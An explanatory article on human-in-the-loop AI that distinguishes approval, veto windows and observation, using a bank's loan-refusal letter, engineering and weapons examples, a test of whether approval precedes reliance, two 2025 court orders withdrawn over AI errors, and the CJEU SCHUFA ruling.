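# Human-in-the-Loop AI: When a Person's Approval Gives an AI Output Its Authority

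## What approval adds to an AI output

In human-in-the-loop AI, an AI system does part of a job and a person has to act before the result takes effect. People use the phrase loosely, but here the person's act is an approval, so nothing the system produces counts until someone with the right to accept it does so. Versions of this arrangement exist in lending, engineering and weapons control.

A bank's AI system, for example, might check a loan applicant's income and debts against the bank's lending rules and draft a letter refusing the loan. The letter is an output, which is anything an AI system produces that someone could act on, such as a credit score or a proposed payment. Under the bank's rules, the letter has no effect until a credit officer, the approver, accepts it. Her acceptance of this one letter is the approval. The letter then appears in the applicant's online account. This is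 its release, the moment when someone other than the approver can access it. The applicant reads it and gives up on the house he wanted, and a colleague at the bank closes the file. Both are relying on the letter, which means acting on it or treating it as settled. They are entitled to do so because the officer's approval gave the letter authority without changing its wording.

The bank chose to require the officer's approval, and it could give the same software more or less freedom. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) sorts AI agents in finance (systems that carry out many steps by themselves, using software tools) by how much a firm lets them do. In lending, an agent that only assists retrieves credit data, one that recommends proposes terms, one that acts with approval issues the terms a person has approved, and an autonomous agent approves, denies or prices the loan itself.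 The underlying model may be the same at every level, but the level changes how much the bank must be able to show afterwards, since a lender that declines a loan must explain why. In one of Han's experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the lending threshold, and an auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal. An officer's approval does not solve this by itself, because an officer who saw only the score cannot reconstruct the decision either.

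### Authority and correctness

Approval gives an output authority but doesn't make it correct, although people often treat it as a mark of quality. Suppose the system counts a debt that the applicant repaid last year, and the officer misses the mistake and accepts the letter. The refusal is wrong, but it is still the bank's decision, so the colleague who closes the file has done nothing improper and the applicant has a decision to contest. A correct output can also lack authority. If a clerk posts the draft before the officer has looked at it, the letter reports a decision that the bank has not made, even if the draft is right on every point.

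Tan (2026) writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness". Tan's framework for safety-critical engineering includes a category for work that an AI system drafts and that leaves the firm only when an identified, authorised person explicitly accepts it, perhaps after revising it. Before a firm may use this arrangement, it must decide who that person is and what authority they hold. It must also keep a record of the acceptance, of which parts came from AI, and of the reasons and evidence behind the decision. The arrangement guarantees that no AI draft goes out without an authorised person's acceptance, but it does not establish how likely an accepted draft is to be right. Tan leaves open whether AI help makes the approver's decisions better or worse. It could make them worse through automation bias, the tendency to accept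 a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Tan also worked through a real case, the structural analysis of a wing spar (the main beam inside an aircraft wing). An AI system wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry, and the program entered the analysis because it had passed all 23 automatic checks. So a person's approval is only one source of authority; an organisation can also decide in advance that whatever passes a certain test may go forward. Later, some of the calculated stresses came out on the safe side, but the evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough fell short of the standard Tan had set beforehand. Those results may well have been right, but they could not yet count as a pass, so they went to an engineer for judgment.

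One reason to keep a person involved, even when automatic checks work well, is that checking an output is a different job from answering for it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) holds that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes work would still need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. This claim is about what decision-makers owe the people affected by their decisions, so no accuracy figure could settle it. According to *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), good evidence for an action does not amount to permission to take it, and a model's certainty gives it no right to decide.

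Approval changes who may act on the letter and who answers for it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates these two effects. Authority is permission to commit the organisation, and accountability is the duty to give an account to a body that can question it. The same person usually holds both, and Hill worries that this person may know much less than the approval implies. He describes a chain in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious error, but an important caveat is lost. The same could happen to the loan. An early note might read "income too low on the documents received so far" but reach the officer's screen as "income too low".

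### In, on and out of the loop

The easiest way to tell the usual labels apart is to ask what happens if the officer does nothing. If she is in the loop, the letter stays a draft. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents inside companies, applies the same rule to sensitive actions such as permanently blocking a bank account. The agent can start the action, but only the organisation can authorise it to continue. The system ends the action if it is rejected, and ends or holds it if no answer comes in time.

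If the officer is on the loop, the letter goes out automatically unless she stops or changes it. The bank might give her a veto window, a limited time in which a person may stop an output that otherwise takes effect automatically, by letting her object until five o'clock. If she does nothing, the letter goes out, whereas it would have been held back if she were in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the officer is out of the loop, the letter goes out without anyone's involvement.

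The best arrangement for a task depends partly on how much time there is to decide. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It recommends a person on the loop where people may be too slow to decide each case, and nobody in the loop where regular contact with an operator is impossible. By that standard, a refusal letter is a good candidate for approval because it can wait a day. A bank that wanted to drop the officer would have to justify it by the number of letters or the cost of her time rather than by urgency.

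Under time pressure, approval can become hard to distinguish from a veto, as air defence examples in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) show. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, sends an operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. Formally, this is approval. Accounts conflict about the American C-RAM, a gun system that destroys incoming rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies the target, but Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, thought the operator had only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if that person could supervise it only in name.

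An observer, such as someone who reads the bank's refusals at the end of the week or goes through the system's logs, learns what happened but cannot change it. The everyday use of "in the loop" obscures the difference between observing and approving. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that when a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and nobody normally expects you to do anything. In a control loop, information comes in and an instruction goes back. A manager who receives the weekly report is in the loop only in the office sense, and receiving it gives no letter any authority.

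Observers can still be valuable. A person looking at a month of refusals might notice that the system turns down nearly everyone from one district, which an officer who sees one letter at a time could easily miss. But Baum and Laux note that a later review of logs, while it can lead to new settings or retraining, does not change the decisions already made. A delay alone does not make someone an observer. If the bank holds a day's letters overnight and releases them only after the officer has gone through the batch, she can still stop any of them.

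Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They cite a typical definition, in which human input stays in the decision process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They call the result humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, because a firm mentions a human in the loop and lets the audience assume that someone is in control. Their complaint is fair for much of what firms write. It applies less to the narrow sense used here, because anyone can check whether the letter goes out when the officer stays silent, though this check doesn't show how she uses her role.

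### Where the phrase comes from

The confusion about "human in the loop" comes partly from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that overseeing AI erodes the skills oversight requires, traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Each field gave the human a different job, and someone using an AI agent today may have all of those jobs at once.

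In aviation, the loop was a piece of control engineering. A controller compares the aircraft's state with the state it should be in and moves the controls to reduce the difference, and the new state feeds into the next comparison. Early aircraft were unstable unless a pilot closed this loop. By the time Smith (1967) wrote in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA series whose tenth volume is titled "Man in the Loop", engineers were describing the pilot with equations much like those for any other component, including a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The pilot's role in this loop was to steer, not to approve an output. Smith observed, though, that autopilots had turned the pilot from a stabilising element into a manager of systems, and that convention gives command to the person on board. A commander needs enough information to use his judgment and some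 means to interrupt the automatic controls. He also has to follow the loop closely enough to take over, so Smith reasoned that designers may as well make him an essential part of it. Smith also saw a drawback, which was that pilots could end up with functions that automatic systems would have handled efficiently. A 1991 account of automation by Billings, which Wilson and colleagues single out, described something closer to approval, called "management by consent".

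The weapons debate made permission the central issue. Human Rights Watch defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. It distinguished them from weapons whose operator can only override them and weapons that need no human at all. It also quoted a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Much of the concern was over who would answer for a wrongful killing if a robot chose the target and fired. Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found none of them satisfactory. A required human command at least identifies someone who made the decision. The credit officer's approval derives more from this use of the phrase than from its use in the cockpit.

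According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), "human in the loop" in machine learning often refers to training in which a system uses input from people to improve. The phrase usually doesn't mean that a person approves the system's outputs. The simplest case of such training is paying workers to label the examples from which a model learns. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the familiar example of someone marking an email as spam, which makes them one of many humans in the filter's loop.

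People who label data or give feedback can contribute a great deal to an AI system, but they don't approve its outputs. When someone marks an email as spam, the email has already arrived, and the click affects how the filter will sort later messages. A worker who labels old loan files as "repaid" or "defaulted" helps to shape a model that may score thousands of applicants, but no applicant's letter depends on the worker's approval, and the label entitles nobody to act on a letter. The worker needs no right to make lending decisions and will not have to defend one. A company can therefore truthfully advertise humans in the loop because people labelled its training data, even if nobody reviews its system's decisions before they go out. The same click can also serve as both approval and training data. When a loan officer accepts a refusal letter, she releases it, and the developer may later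 use her acceptance to train the model, but only the release gives the letter its authority.

### What divides the four views

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what the officer's approval is worth. Some think a required sign-off puts her in the loop, however little thought she gives it, because no letter goes out without it. Others think her approval counts only if she used her own judgment on this applicant's case. Some would rather have people supervise the whole system, with the power and preparation to step in, and expect that to protect applicants better than a signature on every letter. The most sceptical view is that approval mainly shifts blame onto the officer for errors she had little chance of catching.

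Much of the disagreement is about what must happen before anyone relies on the letter, whether that is a click, a careful reading, or a fresh look at the applicant's file. Another part is the factual question of whether approvers catch the errors that reach them. If they approve as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy says, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Another question, likely the refused applicant's first, is who has to answer for a wrong decision: the officer who accepted the letter, the bank that gave her the job, or the company that built the system.

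## The view that a required sign-off puts a person in the loop

On the simplest of the four views, the credit officer is in the loop because the bank's system cannot send a refusal without her sign-off, however carefully or carelessly she reads the letter. "In the loop" then describes how the bank has built the process, so an inspector can establish whether she is in the loop from the software and the bank's rules, without guessing what she was thinking.

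The case for leaving attention out is fairly strong. The officer may be alert at ten in the morning and worn out by four. If her place in the loop depended on her alertness, the same bank with the same software would have a person in the loop for only part of the day, and nobody could tell from outside when that changed. A required sign-off also keeps the bank from refusing anyone by default when it is short of staff. If the officer is ill or has five hundred letters waiting, the refusals pile up as drafts, though the delay may harm applicants.

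The structural view also makes careless approvals easier to describe. Suppose a bank officer approves a wrong refusal letter without reading it. On the structural view, she was in the loop and released the letter carelessly. If a click without reading did not count, the bank would have had no one in the loop for that letter, even though it went out only because she clicked.

### Two definitions

Baum and Laux give the most exact version of this view, and their contrast between a gate and a switch rests on two definitions. Under Definition 1, a person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. The word "effectively" is needed because the bank's system can write the letter by itself but cannot turn the draft into a refusal that anyone may act on without the officer.

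Under Definition 2, a person is on the loop if and only if the process effectively produces an output by default, but she can intervene to prevent, change or override that output, or to change the process. The default is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes.

An officer who looks at a letter and lets it through could fit either definition. If the letter needed her sign-off, she is in the loop, "however routine" the sign-off has become. If it would have gone out anyway, her decision to leave it alone made no difference, but Baum and Laux still see some value in her watching because she would have stopped a faulty letter.

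A person on the loop can also become necessary for a single output. Suppose the officer catches a refusal just before it goes out and replaces it with a request for a newer bank statement. That request would not exist without her, so for this one output she has the same causal role as someone in the loop. She is still not in the loop of the whole process, because that would require her to be necessary for every letter, and she is necessary only for the ones she changes. An inspector who looked only at the bank statement request could not tell whether the bank had a person in the loop or on it.

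Definition 1 covers any necessary contribution, so a clerk who must type in the applicant's income is also in the loop, although he approves nothing. And if two officers can each accept any letter, neither is strictly necessary, since the other could do it. The definition gives a sensible answer only if "the person" means whoever fills the approver's role.

### Levels 5 and 6

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale that ranks automation by how much a machine does without people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built on the scale to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. In a version for air traffic control on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the computer offers no help at the first level. At level 4 it recommends one way to do the task, and by level 7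 it chooses a method, carries it out and then informs the human.

The two levels in between matter most here. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Moving from level 4 to level 5 only saves the credit officer the trouble of posting the letter herself, since she still has to act before it can go. After the move to level 6, the letter goes unless she acts. Baum and Laux argue that because the scale ranks systems by degree, it treats this change in kind as just another increment.

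Newer classifications label each side of the break between levels 5 and 6. The OECD (2021), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on policy, listed low, medium and high autonomy alongside human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, summarises the OECD's levels, and the line between low and medium autonomy falls at that same break.

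Some of the measures in the same survey again combine approval before an action with correction after it. One is a "human intervention rate", which counts how often a supervisor has to approve an action, roll it back or correct it in some other way. Two lending systems that applicants would regard as different could both score 10 per cent, one because an officer had to approve one letter in ten before it left the bank, the other because an officer recalled one in ten after it had gone.

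### One letter, three designs

Suppose the system finishes a refusal letter at two o'clock on Monday, while the officer is in a meeting that lasts until three. The bank could have set up her role in any of three ways.

| Design | If she does nothing | Her position | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | The letter stays a draft | In the loop | This letter, before the applicant sees it |
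| Ten-minute veto window | The letter goes out at 2:10 | On the loop | This letter, until 2:10 |
| Weekly audit on Fridays | The letter goes out at 2:00 | On the loop for later letters, an observer of this one | The system's settings, and so later letters |

Now suppose she skips the meeting, reads the letter closely and agrees with it. If her approval is required, the letter goes out because she accepted it. With a veto window, she does the same work, but the letter goes out at 2:10 just as it would have if she had been away.

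The wording on her screen can mislead. If the bank adds an "approve" button to the veto window so that she can send a letter early, she is still on the loop, because Baum and Laux count confirming an otherwise automatic output as a corrective act. An approval queue can also become a veto window while every screen looks the same, if an engineer tries to reduce backlogs by changing the settings so that letters left unanswered for ten minutes go out.

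If she finds a mistake in the weekly audit on Friday, the bank may reopen the case, but the applicant will have had the refusal since Monday.

None of this shows how the three designs compare in preventing wrong refusals. An officer who spends nine minutes on each letter during the veto window may well stop more errors than one who accepts each draft two seconds after it appears.

### An authorised person and a record

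Definition 1 doesn't address whether the person had any right to approve, which matters to the bank. A temporary worker who borrows the officer's password and accepts the letter has made a necessary contribution to its release. Tan's engineering framework closes this gap because, in the category that relies on human judgment, only the recorded act of an identified, authorised person counts.

The category has two forms. In the first, the AI system advises and the person produces the work. For the loan, the system might list the applicant's debts and flag doubts about his income, and the officer would then write the decision herself. The firm keeps the AI's material, labelled as advice, and never releases it as the decision. In the second form, the person accepts an AI draft, as with the bank's refusal letter. The officer is necessary in both forms, but in the second she takes responsibility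 for a letter that the system wrote.

Tan used both forms in the wing-spar analysis. In six of its 17 units of work, a person decided with AI advice, and in four, a person accepted or rejected something an AI system had produced or helped to draft. Six more used established engineering software with no AI, and the last was the automatically checked geometry program.

One of the four acceptances shows that a person's approval can give a rule authority without revealing a gap in it. An AI system helped draft the rule for judging the calculated stresses, and Tan approved it before any results existed. The rule allowed for a misleading stress peak at the root of the spar, where the model clamps it in place. When the analysis ran, another peak appeared at the tip, where the load enters, which the rule did not cover. The stress figure rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when the calculation used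 a finer grid, far outside the 5 per cent tolerance, so nobody could treat it as settled. Tan recorded the gap but left the rule unchanged, because rewriting it after seeing the results would have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance.

Tan calls the guarantee procedural for this reason, and it includes no error rate. Another category in the framework does include one, because a statistical test decides which outputs to admit and the firm must first measure the test's performance on cases whose correct answers it knows. In the simplest case, if 299 independent admitted outputs contain no errors, the firm can claim with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of admitted outputs are wrong. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 outputs with no errors. The claim holds only while the AI system and the kind of case stay the same. A thousand recorded acceptances by the credit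 officer would not support any such figure, because nobody has compared them with the correct answers.

The framework also separates the kind of arrangement a task needs from whether that arrangement is working. If the bank decides that refusals require a person's acceptance but has not yet given anyone the authority to accept them, refusals stay in that category. Until someone has that authority, the bank may not use AI drafts for refusals and must keep handling them as it did before.

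### Approval for some actions only

A refusal letter has one obvious moment for approval, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions to fulfil a single request, so its developer has to decide which of them need a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design choice, so a very capable model can have the lowest level of autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action.

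At the fourth level, one short of full autonomy, the user is an "approver" but has less control than the name implies. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It picks its own sources and datasets, and returns to the user only for login details, access to an analysis tool, and confirmation that the final report should be a casual document with bullet points. The user therefore approves the report's format but not the data behind its conclusions.

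Under Baum and Laux's definitions, this user is in the loop for the logins and the format. The user is on the loop for the choice of data if they can interrupt the agent, and out of the loop if they can't. None of these definitions fits the agent as a whole, because some of its actions need the user and others go ahead by default. The credit officer is more like the "operator" at level 1, where the agent carries out even its own suggestions only after the user approves them.

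It also matters who decides which actions need approval. If the user lists them beforehand, anyone can read the list and see which actions a person must approve. Beyond the list, the agent has to recognise for itself which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues regard doing this reliably as an open problem. This is awkward for the structural view, because if a lending agent is told to ask an officer about "serious" refusals, whether the officer is in the loop for a particular applicant depends on how the model classifies his case that day. Inspecting the software beforehand will not fully settle it.

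Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by experiment. Evaluators first run the agent without help from the user, then add approvals, and then add fuller forms of involvement until the agent reaches a set standard. The first run comes close to testing what happens if the person does nothing. But if the agent fails that run, it may have stopped because it needed permission or because it was not good enough to finish. The evaluators would need the log of the agent's requests to tell which.

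### Where the process begins and ends

Baum and Laux define both positions with respect to a particular process, which invites the objection that whoever sets the limits of the process also decides the answer. Their example is a self-driving car, and whether its driver is in the loop depends on which process is meant. The car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by default, but the driver can override it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to step in, although the driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

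The bank's officer approves every refusal letter, but the credit score behind the letter may also go into a shared database, where the credit card department's software uses it to cut the applicant's spending limit without her involvement. The bank could exploit this by advertising a human in the loop for "credit decisions", even though she approves only the letters.

The view could also put someone in the loop who acts well before a letter is written. A manager who renews permission for the whole system every January is, in a sense, necessary for each letter sent that year. Baum and Laux exclude this manager because their definitions cover only the time when the system is handling cases. They treat someone who sets limits in advance, and can revise them later, as being on the loop. The narrow sense of approval also excludes the manager, because the manager has never accepted any particular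 letter.

Tan's framework has a similar difficulty. It divides a job into units and gives each its own arrangement, and Tan accepts that different divisions may lead to different arrangements. The firm must therefore show that the units together cover the whole job. Otherwise the bank might tell its officer to check only the wording because software checks the figures, while the software checks only that the figures add up, and nobody would check whether the applicant still owes the debt.

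The objection is right that "in the loop" means little until someone names the process. It is weaker against a claim that names the output and the moment, such as "no refusal letter reaches an applicant until a credit officer has accepted it", because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on how the bank draws its diagrams.

### The rubber stamp

An officer who accepts two hundred letters an hour without reading them satisfies Definition 1. Many people consider this reason enough to reject the definition, since they expect a human in the loop to be some kind of safeguard.

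Baum and Laux accept the consequence, replying that their definitions describe structure and do not certify that the structure makes anyone safer. They add that a person who rubber-stamps every decision is not an overseer, because they reserve "oversight" for a supervisory role that requires preparation and a real ability to step in. Legal tests for meaningful involvement also require more than a position in the process.

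Definition 1 also separates how a person thinks from whether she is in the loop. A judge who weighs a computer's estimate of reoffending against his own reading of the case is in the loop, and so is a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through the system's overlay. But the judge is in a much better position to notice when the machine is wrong, because he could have reached the same view without it and the surgeon could not.

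The definition excludes the most extreme form of rubber-stamping, in which the officer installs a script that accepts every letter for her. She is then no longer in the loop, because the letters go out while she does nothing. But the definition still counts her as in the loop if she clicks to accept every letter herself.

Another way to exclude rubber-stamping without judging anyone's attention is to set stricter requirements for how the system uses the person's answer. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the AI system as a computer that can pause to query a person, and examine whether the person's answer can change which output the system produces. A driver whose route planner offers one route to accept or reject has only "trivial monitoring", which they place close to being on the loop. If the planner offers several routes, the driver makes a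 real choice at the end, and if it queries the driver throughout, the two work out the route together. By this standard, a credit officer who can only accept or reject a finished letter barely counts as being in the loop, however carefully she reads it.

The disagreement is over whether stopping an output counts as changing the result. Chiodo and colleagues don't count stopping as a possible outcome, although they call the power to stop a crucial safety role. Their scheme therefore puts the approval design and the ten-minute veto window in the same class, since in both the officer can only prevent the letter from going out. This classification makes sense for judging how much of her judgment went into the letter, but it is less useful for determining what gave the letter its authority, because it doesn't account for whether the letter goes out when she is away from her desk.

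Human limits are a problem for their standard too. In principle, a system that asks twenty yes-or-no questions along the way could instead offer one choice at the end from a list of more than a million options. A computer might treat the two as equivalent, but nobody could read the list. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it is hard to prove that a system isn't ignoring the answers it collects. The power only to accept or reject is cruder. The officer cannot remove the repaid debt from the calculation, but she can keep the wrong refusal from reaching the applicant if she notices the mistake.

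## Testing whether approval came before reliance

To find out whether anyone relied on an AI output before it was approved, an inspector has to compare the time of the approval with the time when someone first relied on the output in any form. A bank can truthfully say that no refusal letter leaves without an officer's approval, even though people acted on the refusal before the officer approved it. The letter is often the last form a refusal takes, and an hour earlier a branch employee may have seen the refusal as a score on a screen, or someone may have mentioned it on the phone.

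The comparison takes six steps. No single source sets them all out, so this procedure combines several sources, which are cited with the steps.

1. Fix the exact version of the output. If someone edits the letter after the officer accepts it, her acceptance covers only the old text. Papantoniou and Hilton (2026), in *ANASSA*, a design for AI agents that work with maps and location data, require a system to keep the versions and settings behind each result.
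2. List everyone the output reaches, including people who see it marked "preliminary".
3. Find the first moment when any of them relies on it, which may come well before the formal decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice looked behind a bank's refusal to the credit score that had led to it.
4. Find the approving act, and check that the person who performed it had the right to do so. Tan's engineering framework asks for both an identified person and the authority to accept.
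5. Compare the times. The approval has to be earlier than the first reliance.
6. Ask whether the output would have gone out anyway. This is the question by which Baum and Laux decide whether a person is in the loop, and it exposes an approval of a letter that a timer was about to send.

The first five steps check a condition that is easy to write down. Let *v* be one version of an output, and let *t*(*r*, *v*) be the time when a person *r* first relies on it. The output passes if, for every person *r* who relies on *v*, there is an act *a* such that:

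- *a* is an approval of *v*,
- the person who performed *a* had the right to approve *v*, and
- time(*a*) < *t*(*r*, *v*).

An output fails the test if anyone relies on it before an authorised person approves it, even if everyone else waits. The inspector therefore needs to know only when an authorised person first approved the output and when anyone first relied on it. Reading an output to decide whether to approve it does not count as reliance, because otherwise no output could pass.

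The condition also holds trivially for an output that nobody relies on. If a draft refusal sits on a public web page for an hour and nobody opens it, the bank passes, but only by luck. A stricter rule requires approval before release. Nobody can rely on a letter they haven't received, so a bank that keeps each letter locked until the officer accepts it doesn't have to check whether staff or customers acted on it too early, though the officer herself still could.

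### A log that looks right

Here is an invented log from one morning at a bank branch.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The AI system's score, with a recommendation to refuse, appears on branch staff's screens, marked "preliminary" |
| 09:02 | A branch employee tells the customer that the bank will not lend to him |
| 09:40 | The manager approves the refusal |
| 10:00 | The bank sends the refusal letter |

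The bank's file on this customer contains the manager's approval, followed twenty minutes later by the letter. An auditor who looked only at the file would find nothing wrong. The letter passes the test because nobody could rely on it before 10:00.

The score and recommendation fail this test. They reached the branch staff at 09:00, and the employee relied on them at 09:02 by telling the customer he would not get the loan. No authorised person accepted the refusal until 09:40. By then the customer might have withdrawn his offer on a house. If the manager had rejected the recommendation, the bank would have had to ring the customer and retract its answer.

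The customer already had his answer when the manager approved the letter, and he would have had it even if she had been ill that day. She may have done nothing wrong. The letter could not have gone out without her, and she may have spent most of those 38 minutes reading the file carefully.

Labelling the score "preliminary" did not help, because the employee could still see it. The bank could fix this by showing branch staff only "under review" until the manager has decided. It could also give the employee the right to refuse loans himself. If he had considered the recommendation and accepted it, his words at 09:02 might then count as an approval, and the manager's signature at 09:40 would add nothing to the refusal's authority.

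Small changes to the log would change the result. If the employee had seen the score at 09:00 and said nothing until 09:40, the score would have passed, although only his discretion would have prevented an unapproved refusal. If a clerk had changed the stated reason for refusal from "income too low" to "existing debts" at 09:50, the letter sent at 10:00 would have failed, because the manager had approved a different letter.

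### Two court orders

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI tools. Both later explained that a draft had gone onto the docket, the court's official record of a case, before the usual review.

A temporary restraining order from Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, appeared on the docket on Sunday, July 20. It blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. Both sides then noticed serious mistakes, according to *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (Corder, 2025). The order named the wrong parties, quoted words that the law does not contain, and relied on four people's declarations that were not in the record. In a letter that October to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity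 to help with drafting. The order on the docket was an early draft that had skipped his chambers' several levels of review. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion of June 30. A lawyer for CorMedix found that the opinion gave the opposite of the actual outcome for three earlier cases and contained several invented quotations, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research, against the rules of his chambers, and that this opinion too was an early draft that should never have reached the docket.

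People relied on both drafts. On July 21 the Associated Press (2025) reported that Wingate had pointed to cases in which the law was already having an impact. The withdrawn order described effects at three state universities, but the state's lawyers said the lawsuit contained no such allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The Neals draft remained posted for more than three weeks, and in that time shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited it to support their case. They dropped the citation after the company's lawyers pointed out the errors, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*.

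Both judges kept their results. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, and Neals (2025), in the final *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* opinion dated August 19, again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Each judge may have settled the outcome before anyone started writing. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, described that practice in the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*. She discussed each issue with a clerk, who then wrote a first draft knowing how she wanted to rule. She reviewed the draft and often edited it heavily. A judge who works this way approves the result before approving the text. The Outlook shareholders needed the text, since lawyers in another case cite an opinion for its reasoning.

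Whether the withdrawn drafts count as approved under the test depends partly on whether they were signed, which the public accounts don't establish. Neither judge's letter mentions a signature on the draft. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in both cases the judges "signed the final rulings", which could mean the drafts or their replacements. The ABA Journal gives a signing date only for Wingate's replacement.

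If the drafts had no signature, they fail at the fourth step, because nobody can point to an approving act. If they had one, both would pass on paper, because the file would show an authorised approval before anyone relied on them. But a signature is only evidence of approval, and sometimes weak evidence. Wingate's own letter ends with "/s/" and his typed name, which anyone preparing a document can add. If a clerk typed that mark into the draft, the judge had approved nothing. If the judge signed the draft without reading it, the approval did come before reliance, so the test can't detect the problem. The test checks only the order of events, and whether such an approval should count is a question about judgment.

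The date stamped on Wingate's replacement order can mislead. The court's stamp reads July 20, but he dated and signed the order July 22. Anyone comparing the stamp with the July 21 news reports would conclude that the approved order came first, although the reporters had read a different document. Corder called this backdating. Wingate replied in his letter that the docket showed the true history, because his clerk had updated the July 20 entry to show the replacement and added a separate entry on July 23. The state's lawyers had asked him to put the old version back beside the new one. He refused in an order quoted in the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*, and later explained that he hadn't wanted anyone to cite a flawed draft.

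The judges describe remedies that deal mainly with the quality of the drafts. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft before it reaches him, with printouts of all the cases it cites. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review. Under guidance that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described to the Senate, users should likewise verify everything AI produces. These steps should catch more invented quotations, but both judges say that review already existed and that the drafts bypassed it. Neither describes a change to the docketing step, such as a system that rejects any order the judge has not released himself. In Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025), Bruce Green, a professor of legal ethics, doubted that the premature posting was a rare accident and asked whether it was just an incredible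 coincidence that both drafts released by mistake also involved misuse of AI. If he is right, other unreviewed drafts may have gone out unnoticed because they contained no errors glaring enough for a lawyer to complain about.

### When a score is already the decision

The judges' drafts were at least supposed to be the decision. In lending, an output may settle a case even though everyone involved describes it as only information.

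That was the dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a woman, whom the court calls OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held on her. It told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but called the details a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

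Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, one made without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This rule did not apply to SCHUFA if it only supplied information. A German court asked the CJEU whether the rule applied.

The court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision. Because the regulation does not define the word, the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness (paragraphs 44 to 46). Second, automated processing alone must produce the decision, which nobody disputed for the score (paragraph 47). Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low (paragraphs 48 and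 49). When a score plays "a determining role" in this way, producing the score is itself the decision, even though the bank acts later (paragraph 50).

The court also worried that if the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of it, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency reached the number. The ruling does not ban scoring, since an automated decision remains lawful if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include a right to human intervention, but someone who corrects a decision afterwards at the applicant's request did not approve it beforehand.

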